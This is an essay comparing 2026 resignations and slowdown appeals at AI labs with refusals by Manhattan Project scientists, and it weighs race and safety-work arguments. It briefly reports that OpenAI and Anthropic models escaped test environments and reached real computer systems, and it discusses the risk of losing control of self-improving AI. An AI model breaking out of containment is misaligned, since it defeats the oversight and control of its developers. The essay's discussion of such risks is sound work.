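Coxon ended by asking other researchers at the labs whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan took this as a call to follow his lead, but Coxon did not ask anyone to resign there, and researchers can call for different conditions while staying at a lab. He had some conditions in mind, and the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as writing that a solution might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon himself was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An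 Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### Two colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, but feared what might come from AI systems that help to build more capable successors.

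Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and The Next Web points out that many serious researchers would put it far lower, but it is not eccentric. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, answered at greater length and in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees are generally the most concerned. He said they carry on because they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He also said that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no robust way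 to align them. The plan, so far as there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people could. Marks works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make the worst outcomes less likely.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left. Coxon trained models, while Hubinger and Marks study how to make them safe. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone can reasonably stop doing the first job and keep doing the second. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are therefore little help in judging whether another pretraining researcher should have stayed.

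Marks's account of the plan makes the position of safety researchers less comfortable. The plan is for AI systems to align their successors, so it depends on more capabilities work to build systems that can do this. A safety researcher who stays also adds to the company's reputation for care. Physicists raised roughly the same objection to taking missile-defence money for harmless research.

Rotblat's colleagues did not hear his real reasons when he left, whereas Coxon's colleagues heard his when the public did. Some of them publicly confirmed that Coxon had described their views correctly. Joe Benton, a third Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

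### What Anthropic said, and what followed

Anthropic's spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its policy on when to slow development. Anthropic also wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. This did not quite answer Coxon's objection to building such models at all.

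Dario Amodei, the chief executive, went further on 12 September. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" to advance alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to paddo, he told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but had written in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". If so, he accepted Coxon's account of the danger but rejected the ban Coxon had suggested.

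The idea of a slowdown was already spreading when Coxon resigned, so the resignation may not have prompted Amodei's call for one four days later. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a post two days before the resignation favouring both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the pace. OpenAI did not stop building. On the day Coxon left, the company told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

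Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that more than 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts overnight, and paddo put the first post's views at 169 million by 13 September. Leike's resignation post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million. Some of the publicity for Coxon's posts was planned. paddo writes that sceptics noticed The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Wiener, by comparison, had not planned to publish his letter.

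Lichtenberg thinks good timing helped Coxon more than the argument did. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so Coxon had an audience that already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also points out that repetition can make people believe a claim whether or not it is true, so the size of the audience does not make Coxon more credible than Hinton or Sharma. The newsletter Interconnects similarly calls the resignation a "fairly innocuous event" that came in a very different environment from earlier ones. Paddo gives more weight to the replies, in which people still working at Anthropic turned one man's claim into something like a disclosure. Both explanations are plausible, and the viewing figures cannot distinguish between them.

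Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that governments had to step in whether the warnings were true or were marketing ahead of the companies' public share offerings. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the speaker of New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of AI bills.

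Four months of one researcher's work cannot have mattered much to Anthropic's schedule. Whatever Coxon achieved, he achieved by being heard.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, an AI safety research scientist at Google DeepMind, left in 2026 over a military contract after spending about three months trying to stop it. Most of the public information about his campaign comes from Turner, who chose not to quote private conversations, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

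Turner's objections began in January, after federal agents killed at least two people, including Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and wanted it to stop. He was then drawn into a larger dispute over the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies to supply their models for all lawful uses. In late February the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain unless the company gave up its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic refused, and Turner wanted Google to refuse as well.

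Turner did not think mass resignations would work. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit, because a few hard-to-replace people drive each team. He thought ten of those people might be enough, and soon settled on one, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the work on its Gemini models. Turner also thought a large group would be fragile, because management could offer some members huge bonuses to stay and the rest would lose heart.

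Dean signed a public pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed it, as did DeepMind as an organisation.

To show Dean that he would have support, Turner organised a petition asking him to do everything he could to stop any deal that crossed those lines. About 250 employees signed within a day or two. In March Dean and other AI researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. According to a press report that month, some officials had become warier of Google because its employees had signed the brief and because the company had dropped a military contract after staff protests in 2018.

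Turner then took holiday to write 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, with advice from specialists in military and surveillance law. He proposed two limits:

- Nobody could use Google's AI in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Defences against incoming munitions would be exempt.
- Nobody could use it to turn bulk data into files on individuals who were not already under investigation.

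A review body of seven senior staff, chosen by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose this to all AI staff in a yearly report. Google would accept "all lawful use" only if the government showed it the legal memos explaining why the intended uses were lawful, and could still decline uses that broke its own limits. These demands were fairly modest, and Turner had added some that he expected to bargain away.

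At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Several senior employees had told Turner that they would object firmly if Dean did, but apparently he never did. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they never did. Late that month, over 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work.

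Google signed anyway, as was reported on 27 April. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

Google's managers told staff that supplying its commercial models on standard industry terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Hassabis said in an interview that companies needed to work with governments because the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He insisted that Google's principles had not changed, and that the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the harm. Turner replied that in February 2025 Hassabis had co-written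 the announcement that removed Google's explicit bans on weapons and surveillance work. Turner is right that this was a change, but Google had not given up all restraint. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg, although the official reason was a lack of resources.

It is unclear whether ten irreplaceable people could have stopped the contract, because ten such people never threatened to leave together. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean did not threaten to resign, but Dean may have pressed hard in private and lost. A refusal would not have left the Pentagon without AI, since it signed similar agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX. Turner accepted that a rival would have supplied the military anyway, but he thought that a second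 large company refusing alongside Anthropic might have encouraged others.

Until then, Turner had argued mainly about outcomes. He worried, for example, that nobody trained to spot deception would be reading the models' reasoning inside a classified data centre. But he left because, once Google had signed the contract, he could not make himself work: "My brain said 'no.'" He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and left without another job. He knew of one other person who resigned over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Like Meitner, Turner left because he could not bear to take part, and he did not claim that his absence would change anything.

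### Asking for a slowdown from inside

Far more employees have asked for restraint while keeping their jobs. In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, staff at several frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signers in July, and Nolan, writing on 9 September, reports more than 1,300, presumably because people kept signing. The signers included Pachocki and some of Anthropic's founders.

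Marks, who signed, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely. The signers were asking the government to act, as staff at weapons laboratories did when they asked Congress to limit missile defence in 1986. The physicists who signed the campus pledge went further and promised to refuse to take part themselves. People who run the companies supported this letter, whereas Szilard's petition had no such backing. If Marks is right that senior employees are the most worried, and Turner is right that a few such people have most of the bargaining power, then the employees best placed to demand a slowdown already want one. Each may still fear that a rival would not slow down.

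Huamani reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both said that summer they were pausing some evaluations to add monitoring and guardrails, after their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. But Nolan wrote that both companies were reportedly also working on more powerful models, and that their executives hoped to use such models to work out how to make later ones safe. Employees who want to slow down but keep building those models are in much the same position as Robert Wilson's colleagues in the spring of 1945.

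Public resignations are a poor guide to how many people have refused. A researcher who turns down a pretraining job or moves to safety work has no reason to announce it. A count of public resignations in 1945 would have missed Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project without a public announcement.

Few of these people seem to have had the earlier refusals in mind. Marks does not mention Rotblat or Wiener in his post, nor does Turner in explaining why he left, and neither name appears in the passages of Coxon's posts that reporters quoted. Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook. Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about pursuing whatever is "technically sweet", but that he no longer did so. Journalists have made their own comparisons. The profile of Coxon opens with Oppenheimer at the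 first bomb test, and Tech Brew's reporter compared Sharma to Einstein, who was said to have wished he had become a watchmaker. Both are odd comparisons for someone who resigned, since Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos until after the bombs had fallen and Einstein never worked there.

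## How far do the weapons cases carry over to AI capabilities work?

Few of the people who left AI companies seem to have been thinking of Rotblat or Wiener, but the older cases might still be good precedents for what they did. Capabilities work resembles weapons work only in some respects, and each difference makes it easier or harder to argue from the 1940s cases that a researcher should refuse to do it.

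### What the work is for

People build bombs to destroy things. Rotblat hoped that nobody would use the bomb he worked on, but it had no peaceful use to weigh against the danger. A general AI model has many uses, most of them harmless or good. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before offering shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Companies tend to describe themselves favorably to investors, but a missile manufacturer could hardly claim that purpose for its missiles.

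Wiener's 1947 letter is a poor guide to AI capabilities work. He refused the engineer's request because he thought the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians. He was wrong about missiles, and the same claim is much less true of a system that people use to write software and answer medical questions.

Wiener's writing later that year about the automatic factory is closer to AI. In *Cybernetics*, he called the machines that would run it mechanical slaves and argued that anyone who has to compete with slave labour accepts the conditions of slave labour. He did not know whether it would be good for humanity to be rid of menial work, and was sure only that people should not judge the matter by how much money the machines saved.

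Norbert Wiener thought that suppressing cybernetics would leave it to worse people, so he chose to warn the public and to keep his own work far from war. An AI researcher can easily warn the public but will find it harder to keep their work away from war. Wiener could work on artificial limbs instead of missiles, whereas someone who trains a general model has little say in what people do with it, and a hospital and an army may use the same model.

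The precedent is therefore weaker on this point. Few people would accept that training a general model is wrong whatever the consequences. The argument is somewhat stronger for anyone who, like Carlsmith, thinks AI might kill everybody, because no number of useful applications would make up for that.

### A danger that nobody intends

The scientists who refused in the 1940s were mostly afraid of what governments would do with their work. Many AI researchers are more afraid of losing control of a system, which might then do harm that nobody ordered, including to the people who built it. The closest wartime parallel is the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

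In 1942, when a group of about eight physicists was meeting at Berkeley to discuss the bomb, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and so on around the planet. Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton agreed to stop the project unless further calculations ruled this out.

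Hans Bethe did the first calculation. In a 1991 interview, which Horgan reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked it out in more detail.

Burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it radiates energy away. In a classified report of 1946, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates and called the result the safety factor:

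$$\text{safety factor}=\frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain from fusion}}$$

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, examined whether a bomb could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. It calculated a safety factor, the ratio of the energy that heated air loses to the energy that fusion produces. If this is above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They also estimated that heating enough air to a dangerous temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, all of it consumed. The bomb tested in New Mexico contained about six kilograms of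 plutonium. Even so, they wanted more work done because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Experimental support came in the 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions with a specially built accelerator and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). At the first test, the scientists were therefore relying on theory that nobody had checked by experiment. They were right, and Bethe said he never thought about the atmosphere during the test. Enrico Fermi had jokingly offered to take bets on whether it would catch fire, to relieve the tension.

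In a popular version of the story, the scientists went ahead although they put the chance of destroying the world at about three in a million (Horgan gives one in three million). The number comes from an article by the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

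The Manhattan Project's response to the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a stronger precedent for AI than any of the resignations. Oppenheimer and Compton were prepared to give up the bomb in the middle of a war over a danger that their colleagues could rule out with a calculation. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and nobody can rule that out by calculating a safety factor for a model, because there is no accepted theory of why a trained system ends up with one goal and not another. If Compton was right to insist on an answer first, it is hard to see why AI companies should proceed without one.

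The physicists feared one specific reaction, so they could settle whether it would happen. Hubinger's figure is a judgement about many vaguer possibilities, and no single result could bring it to zero, so a company that waited for proof might wait forever. AI developers can also test weaker systems first and learn from their failures, whereas igniting the atmosphere would have left no chance to try again.

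Learning from weaker systems works only if stronger ones fail in similar ways, and Anthropic is unsure that they will. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's fear that, once AI improves itself, rare failures could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, had a similar worry in 1946 about a planned underwater bomb test. He doubted that even the best minds could imagine what might happen far into new territory.

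The Manhattan Project's handling of the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a precedent for the heads of a project agreeing in advance on what would make them stop. Nobody resigned over that risk, so the episode is not a precedent for withdrawal.

### The race argument

Rotblat lost his reason for working on the bomb when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme. An AI researcher cannot expect similar news, because rival labs publicly release new models every few months. This weakens the precedent, since the argument for taking part because rivals might get there first has a firmer factual basis now than it had in 1944.

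US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument bluntly in September 2026, saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he also said "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead in AI.

A researcher can argue that somebody will build very powerful AI unless everyone stops, and that she cannot make everyone stop. She can add that a careful lab is less likely than a reckless one to cause a catastrophe, and that by joining the careful lab she makes it slightly more likely to build such AI first.

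Let $a$ be the chance of catastrophe if the careful lab wins, and $b$ the chance if the reckless one does. Suppose that joining raises the careful lab's chance of winning by $d$. Her work also speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time for precautions and raises the chance of catastrophe by $e$, whoever wins. Joining lowers the overall risk only if

$$d\,(b-a)>e$$

With invented numbers, let $a$ be 10 per cent, $b$ 20 per cent and $d$ a tenth of a percentage point. The left-hand side is then $0.001\times0.1=0.0001$, or one chance in 10,000. With eight billion lives at stake, that is 800,000 lives on average. This is the race argument at its strongest, and a person who believes these numbers has a serious reason to take the job. But if her work adds more than one chance in 10,000 by speeding everyone up, joining does more harm than good, and nobody can measure either effect that precisely.

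The argument depends heavily on $b-a$, the difference that care makes. That difference can be huge when the danger is deliberate use, since it mattered a great deal whether Hitler or Roosevelt had the only bomb. If the danger is an accident, care helps only if the developer knows what to do, and Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If no lab has one, the careful lab's main advantage is that it might stop in time.

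Compton seems to have thought that the risk of an accident could outweigh even the German threat. Buck's article quotes him as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

Critics reply that the competitors themselves create the race. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that developers press on mainly because they fear falling behind, and that seeking safety by outpacing rivals is an illusion. The atomic bomb is a good example of this. The German programme had foundered by mid-1942, so the Allies had effectively no competitor for the next three years. The weapon they built then gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to hurry to build its own.

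AI companies have real rivals, but each company's progress also gives the others a reason to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it "closes the loop", meaning it gets its AI to build better AI. Staff at any other lab could take that as a reason to do the same. This makes $e$ larger in the formula. But the criticism applies less to a new recruit than to founders and executives, because she did not start the race and cannot end it by staying out.

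Another reply is that the labs may be able to coordinate. Unlike Szilard in 1939, AI developers can talk openly to their rivals, and more than a thousand of them have asked for help slowing down together. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that Nobel laureates and AI experts who met at the Vatican in July called for measures to prevent fully automated self-improvement unless people can monitor and halt it. Anthropic has said the world should have the option of a pause, although Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down alone.

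So far the labs have mostly asked for coordination without achieving it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, points out that technology companies have often asked for one thing in public and paid lobbyists to get the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits. Someone who relies on the race argument should at least want her employer to try to end the race, and should be troubled if it is lobbying against the means of ending it.

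Los Alamos also raises doubt about whether the race is why people carry on. Most of the scientists kept working after Germany was out of the war, and some had misunderstood the plan before that. In IEER's *Always the Target*, Glenn Seaborg recalled that until Germany surrendered, he thought the bomb was meant for Germany. David Hawkins, the laboratory's historian, said the scientists had no idea that officials had discussed Germany as a target and apparently ruled it out.

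AI companies have motives besides the race, and Marks named commercial incentives as one. A researcher can ask herself whether her employer would slow down if its rivals disappeared. If she thinks it would not, the race does not explain what the company is doing, though it may explain why she joined.

### Staying to do safety work

Many researchers who accept that the danger is real conclude that careful people should stay and do safety work. If the company is going to build the system anyway, it is better to have someone checking it. Insiders see problems before the public does, and they can argue with managers. If everyone who worries about the danger leaves, the work will be left to people who don't.

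The bomb project's closest equivalent to safety work at an AI company was the ignition calculation. Konopinski's finding that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere helped the project by removing a reason not to test one. But Oppenheimer and Compton had agreed to stop if the answer was bad. Safety work is easy to defend when a bad result would stop the project, but it mostly helps the company carry on if a bad result would only lengthen a list of warnings.

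The main reply to the argument for staying at an AI lab is that safety work there also supports capabilities work. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so research on making models obey is also product development. A lab's reputation for care reassures regulators and attracts recruits, some of whom then do capabilities work.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Computing power is a crude measure of effort, and some safety research needs little of it. Still, a safety researcher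 at Anthropic contributes to a small part of the work, while the company's reputation for safety benefits all of it.

The wartime precedent for leaving is weaker for safety researchers, but how much weaker depends on whether anyone acts on their findings. The argument for staying does not extend to people who train models. A careful pretraining researcher may make a model more capable as fast as a careless one, and her worries make the model safer only if she acts on them.

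### Freedom to speak

Rotblat had to hide his reason for leaving, so his resignation could not persuade anyone, whereas Coxon published his reason on the day he left. This strengthens the case for resigning, because researchers who leave a company no longer have to do so quietly. Wiener's letter is a better precedent than Rotblat's departure for what a public resignation might achieve.

Researchers are freer to give their opinions than to show their evidence. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what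 was missing. A researcher who resigns on her own is unlikely to have even that much freedom, so the public has to take some of what she says on trust.

Secrecy was worse in weapons work than it is in AI work. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker and the other young physicists who measured the nitrogen reactions at Oak Ridge why anyone wanted the results. A scientist who does not know what a project is for has no basis for refusing it. People who train frontier models generally know what they are building, so they have less of an excuse.

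### What a refusal can still hold up

How much a resignation slows a project depends on the person's share of the work and on who takes it over, and AI is changing both. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's amended share filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer was adding over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

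Research is moving in the same direction. Soni reports that by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, and worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research. About 30,000 AI agents were active on the main internal platform at any time. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the work Anthropic measured.

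Writing code is not the main limit on progress, so a large rise in code output does not mean that a human refusal now matters only a tenth as much as it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, although engineers were adding 45 times as much code. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

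Suppose a research project needs 100 days of human work, and AI can do 90 days' worth of it almost instantly. The project then takes about ten days, all for the remaining human work. If a tenth of the staff leave and nobody replaces them, it takes about eleven. Without AI, the same departures would have lengthened the project from 100 days to about 111. The delay is the same fraction of the schedule in both cases, but with AI it is about one day instead of eleven.

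In practice a refusal probably loses more force than this, because engineers who no longer write code can take over from colleagues who leave. The part of the work that needs people is also shrinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice compared favourably with the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Directing research consists largely of such choices. Once AI makes them as well as the staff do, the company will lose very little work when someone resigns.

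For now, the people who direct a lab's research probably have most of the power to slow it, but they may not have it for long. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The physicists who kept the Army from putting them in uniform made their demands before Los Alamos opened, and researchers who want to set conditions on AI work also have a reason to act early. Automation affects public warnings less, since their effect depends on whether people listen rather than on how much work the speaker was doing.

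### A written condition for leaving

Suppose a researcher takes a pretraining job because "a less careful lab would get there first". Before she starts, she writes down what evidence would show that this reason no longer holds.

Rotblat's condition was simple enough to write in one line. He would leave if Germany had no bomb programme. This depended on one fact about one country, and Allied investigators could look for evidence in captured laboratories. Once Germany had given up on a bomb, it was also very unlikely to start again before it lost the war. Even so, the condition was hard to apply, and Rotblat stayed for months after he began to doubt the German threat.

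An AI researcher who stays at a lab so that less careful labs don't get there first will find it much harder than the weapons scientists did to state the condition under which she would leave. Several labs in at least two countries are competing, and if one drops out another may take its place. To decide which labs are less careful, she has to judge her own employer too, where she has colleagues she likes and perhaps unvested shares. People disagree about what "there" means, so she may not know when a lab has reached it. The companies own most of the evidence.

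Putting a number in the condition does not necessarily help, as Anthropic's safety policy shows. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) describes the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects its overall progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's findings and thought it already had.

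METR's central estimate was close to two, but Lorica notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 with other labs' models included. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold at the time. METR's team had spent 11 weeks on the question with access to internal data, and one employee applying a similar rule is unlikely to do better.

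A usable condition would depend on events she can observe for herself. It would also have a date, and tell her what to do if the evidence is unclear. She might write that on 1 June 2027 she will stop doing capabilities work if any of the following is true:

- Her lab has trained or released a model in breach of a safety commitment it had published.
- Her lab has refused a verifiable agreement to slow down that its main rivals had accepted.
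- Her lab has led its rivals for six months, on public tests that she names now, and has not used the lead to slow down.
- She cannot name an important precaution that her lab takes and its closest rival does not.

If she is unsure, she will ask a friend who works at neither lab. If the friend is unsure too, she will stop.

The last two conditions test the two parts of her reason. If her lab is well ahead and keeps going just as fast, fear of coming second does not explain its pace. If she cannot point to any extra precaution, she has no grounds for thinking the other lab is less careful. She could check most of this from public information, though a company might hide a broken commitment even from its own staff.

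Probably the most important rule is that a researcher needs to stop capabilities work unless she can show that her reason for doing it still holds. Rotblat kept working until he had good evidence that the German programme did not exist. She can't rely on the same test, because if her rivals are real she could wait for such evidence for the rest of her career. She could stop without leaving the company by asking to move to safety work, if she thinks the lab would act on her findings.

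She might still stop at the wrong moment, perhaps just before her lab slowed down. The facts could also change unexpectedly, as they did for Bethe when Teller found a workable design. She could let herself revise the conditions, but only in writing, before the date, and after explaining the change to the same friend. Robert Wilson's colleagues at Los Alamos had no such rule when they changed their reason for building the bomb at a single meeting. If they had written down the deadline that came with the new reason, one of them might have called another meeting when it passed.

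## Why do writers on AI risk cite these scientists, and how accurately?

The advice to write down in advance when one would leave has already appeared in an online tribute to Rotblat. The writer, a member of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good, drew it from Rotblat's life. This section first checks how often people go to Rotblat or Wiener for such lessons, then asks why they do.

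There is little evidence on how writers on AI risk cite these scientists. In late 2026, the top result of a news search for "Joseph Rotblat artificial intelligence" was Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026), a report on that July's meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican, and none of the eight previews contained Rotblat's name. The top result for Wiener and AI was Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener* (2026), which is about machines replacing workers rather than about refusing military work. These results cannot show which of the four men writers on AI cite most, because there were no matching searches for Oppenheimer and Szilard and no search of research papers.

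Texts that cite Rotblat also tend to mention Oppenheimer or Szilard. In December 2024, the mathematician Y Cooper wrote *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* for Scientific American. It names Oppenheimer six times (counting the film about him) and Rotblat five times, but never Szilard or Wiener. The Common Dreams article against a new Manhattan Project quotes Szilard and Rotblat. Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* begins with Szilard and Einstein. Wiener's admirers seem to be a separate group, and the two articles about him in Technology and Society do not discuss Rotblat. People may therefore hold up both Rotblat and Wiener as models, but not often in the same text.

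### Cooper's essay

Cooper studies the mathematics of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Worried about what the research might lead to, Cooper consulted Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Dijkgraaf suggested looking to Oppenheimer's life for guidance. After reading three biographies of Oppenheimer, Cooper was sure only of not wanting a life like his. The Scientific American essay offers Meitner and Rotblat as alternatives.

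Cooper's main argument is about prestige. Most scientists care about their legacy, so prizes and films influence what they try to become. Cooper wants the public to honour people who pay attention to how others use their work. The argument doesn't depend on whether any resignation slowed a project, so Rotblat can serve as a role model even though his departure hardly affected the work at Los Alamos.

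The modern examples fit less well. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the music-generation team at Stability AI, resigned in 2023 because the company insisted on training models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Cooper calls his stance "evocative of Rotblat", and adds that Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns. Like Rotblat, both men gave up a job on principle. But Rotblat objected to building a bomb he thought unnecessary, while Newton-Rex objected to how his employer got its data, and fair payment would presumably have satisfied him. The two resignations support Cooper's general point about conscience, but they are not evidence that AI is dangerous in the way the bomb was.

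Cooper's other example involves AI. In 2018 Meredith Whittaker spoke up at a Google staff meeting about Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to help with drone targeting and surveillance. Cooper compares this to Meitner's refusal, although Meitner declined to join a project and Whittaker protested from inside a company. Staff pressure eventually made Google drop the work, which makes this the only case in the essay where the objectors stopped what they opposed.

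### Advice from a tribute

The online tribute to Rotblat hardly mentions AI. Its author, who warns that it rests on about a day of research and may contain mistakes, wanted to know why Rotblat left when so many others stayed. The author partly credits moral courage, but mostly Rotblat's circumstances. Rotblat had worked through the arguments for and against a bomb before anyone recruited him, was less absorbed in life at Los Alamos than many of his colleagues, was worried about his family, and talked at length with Bohr.

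The author then turned these observations into personal rules. For any project that raises ethical doubts or will take at least three months of full-time work, the author plans to write down the reasons for doing it and what would be grounds for leaving, preferably before starting, and to show the notes to someone trustworthy. In the notes, the author separates red lines, which would definitely mean leaving, from red flags, which would mean thinking very seriously about it. The author's examples include losing confidence in the integrity of the people in charge and seeing important sources of criticism shut out.

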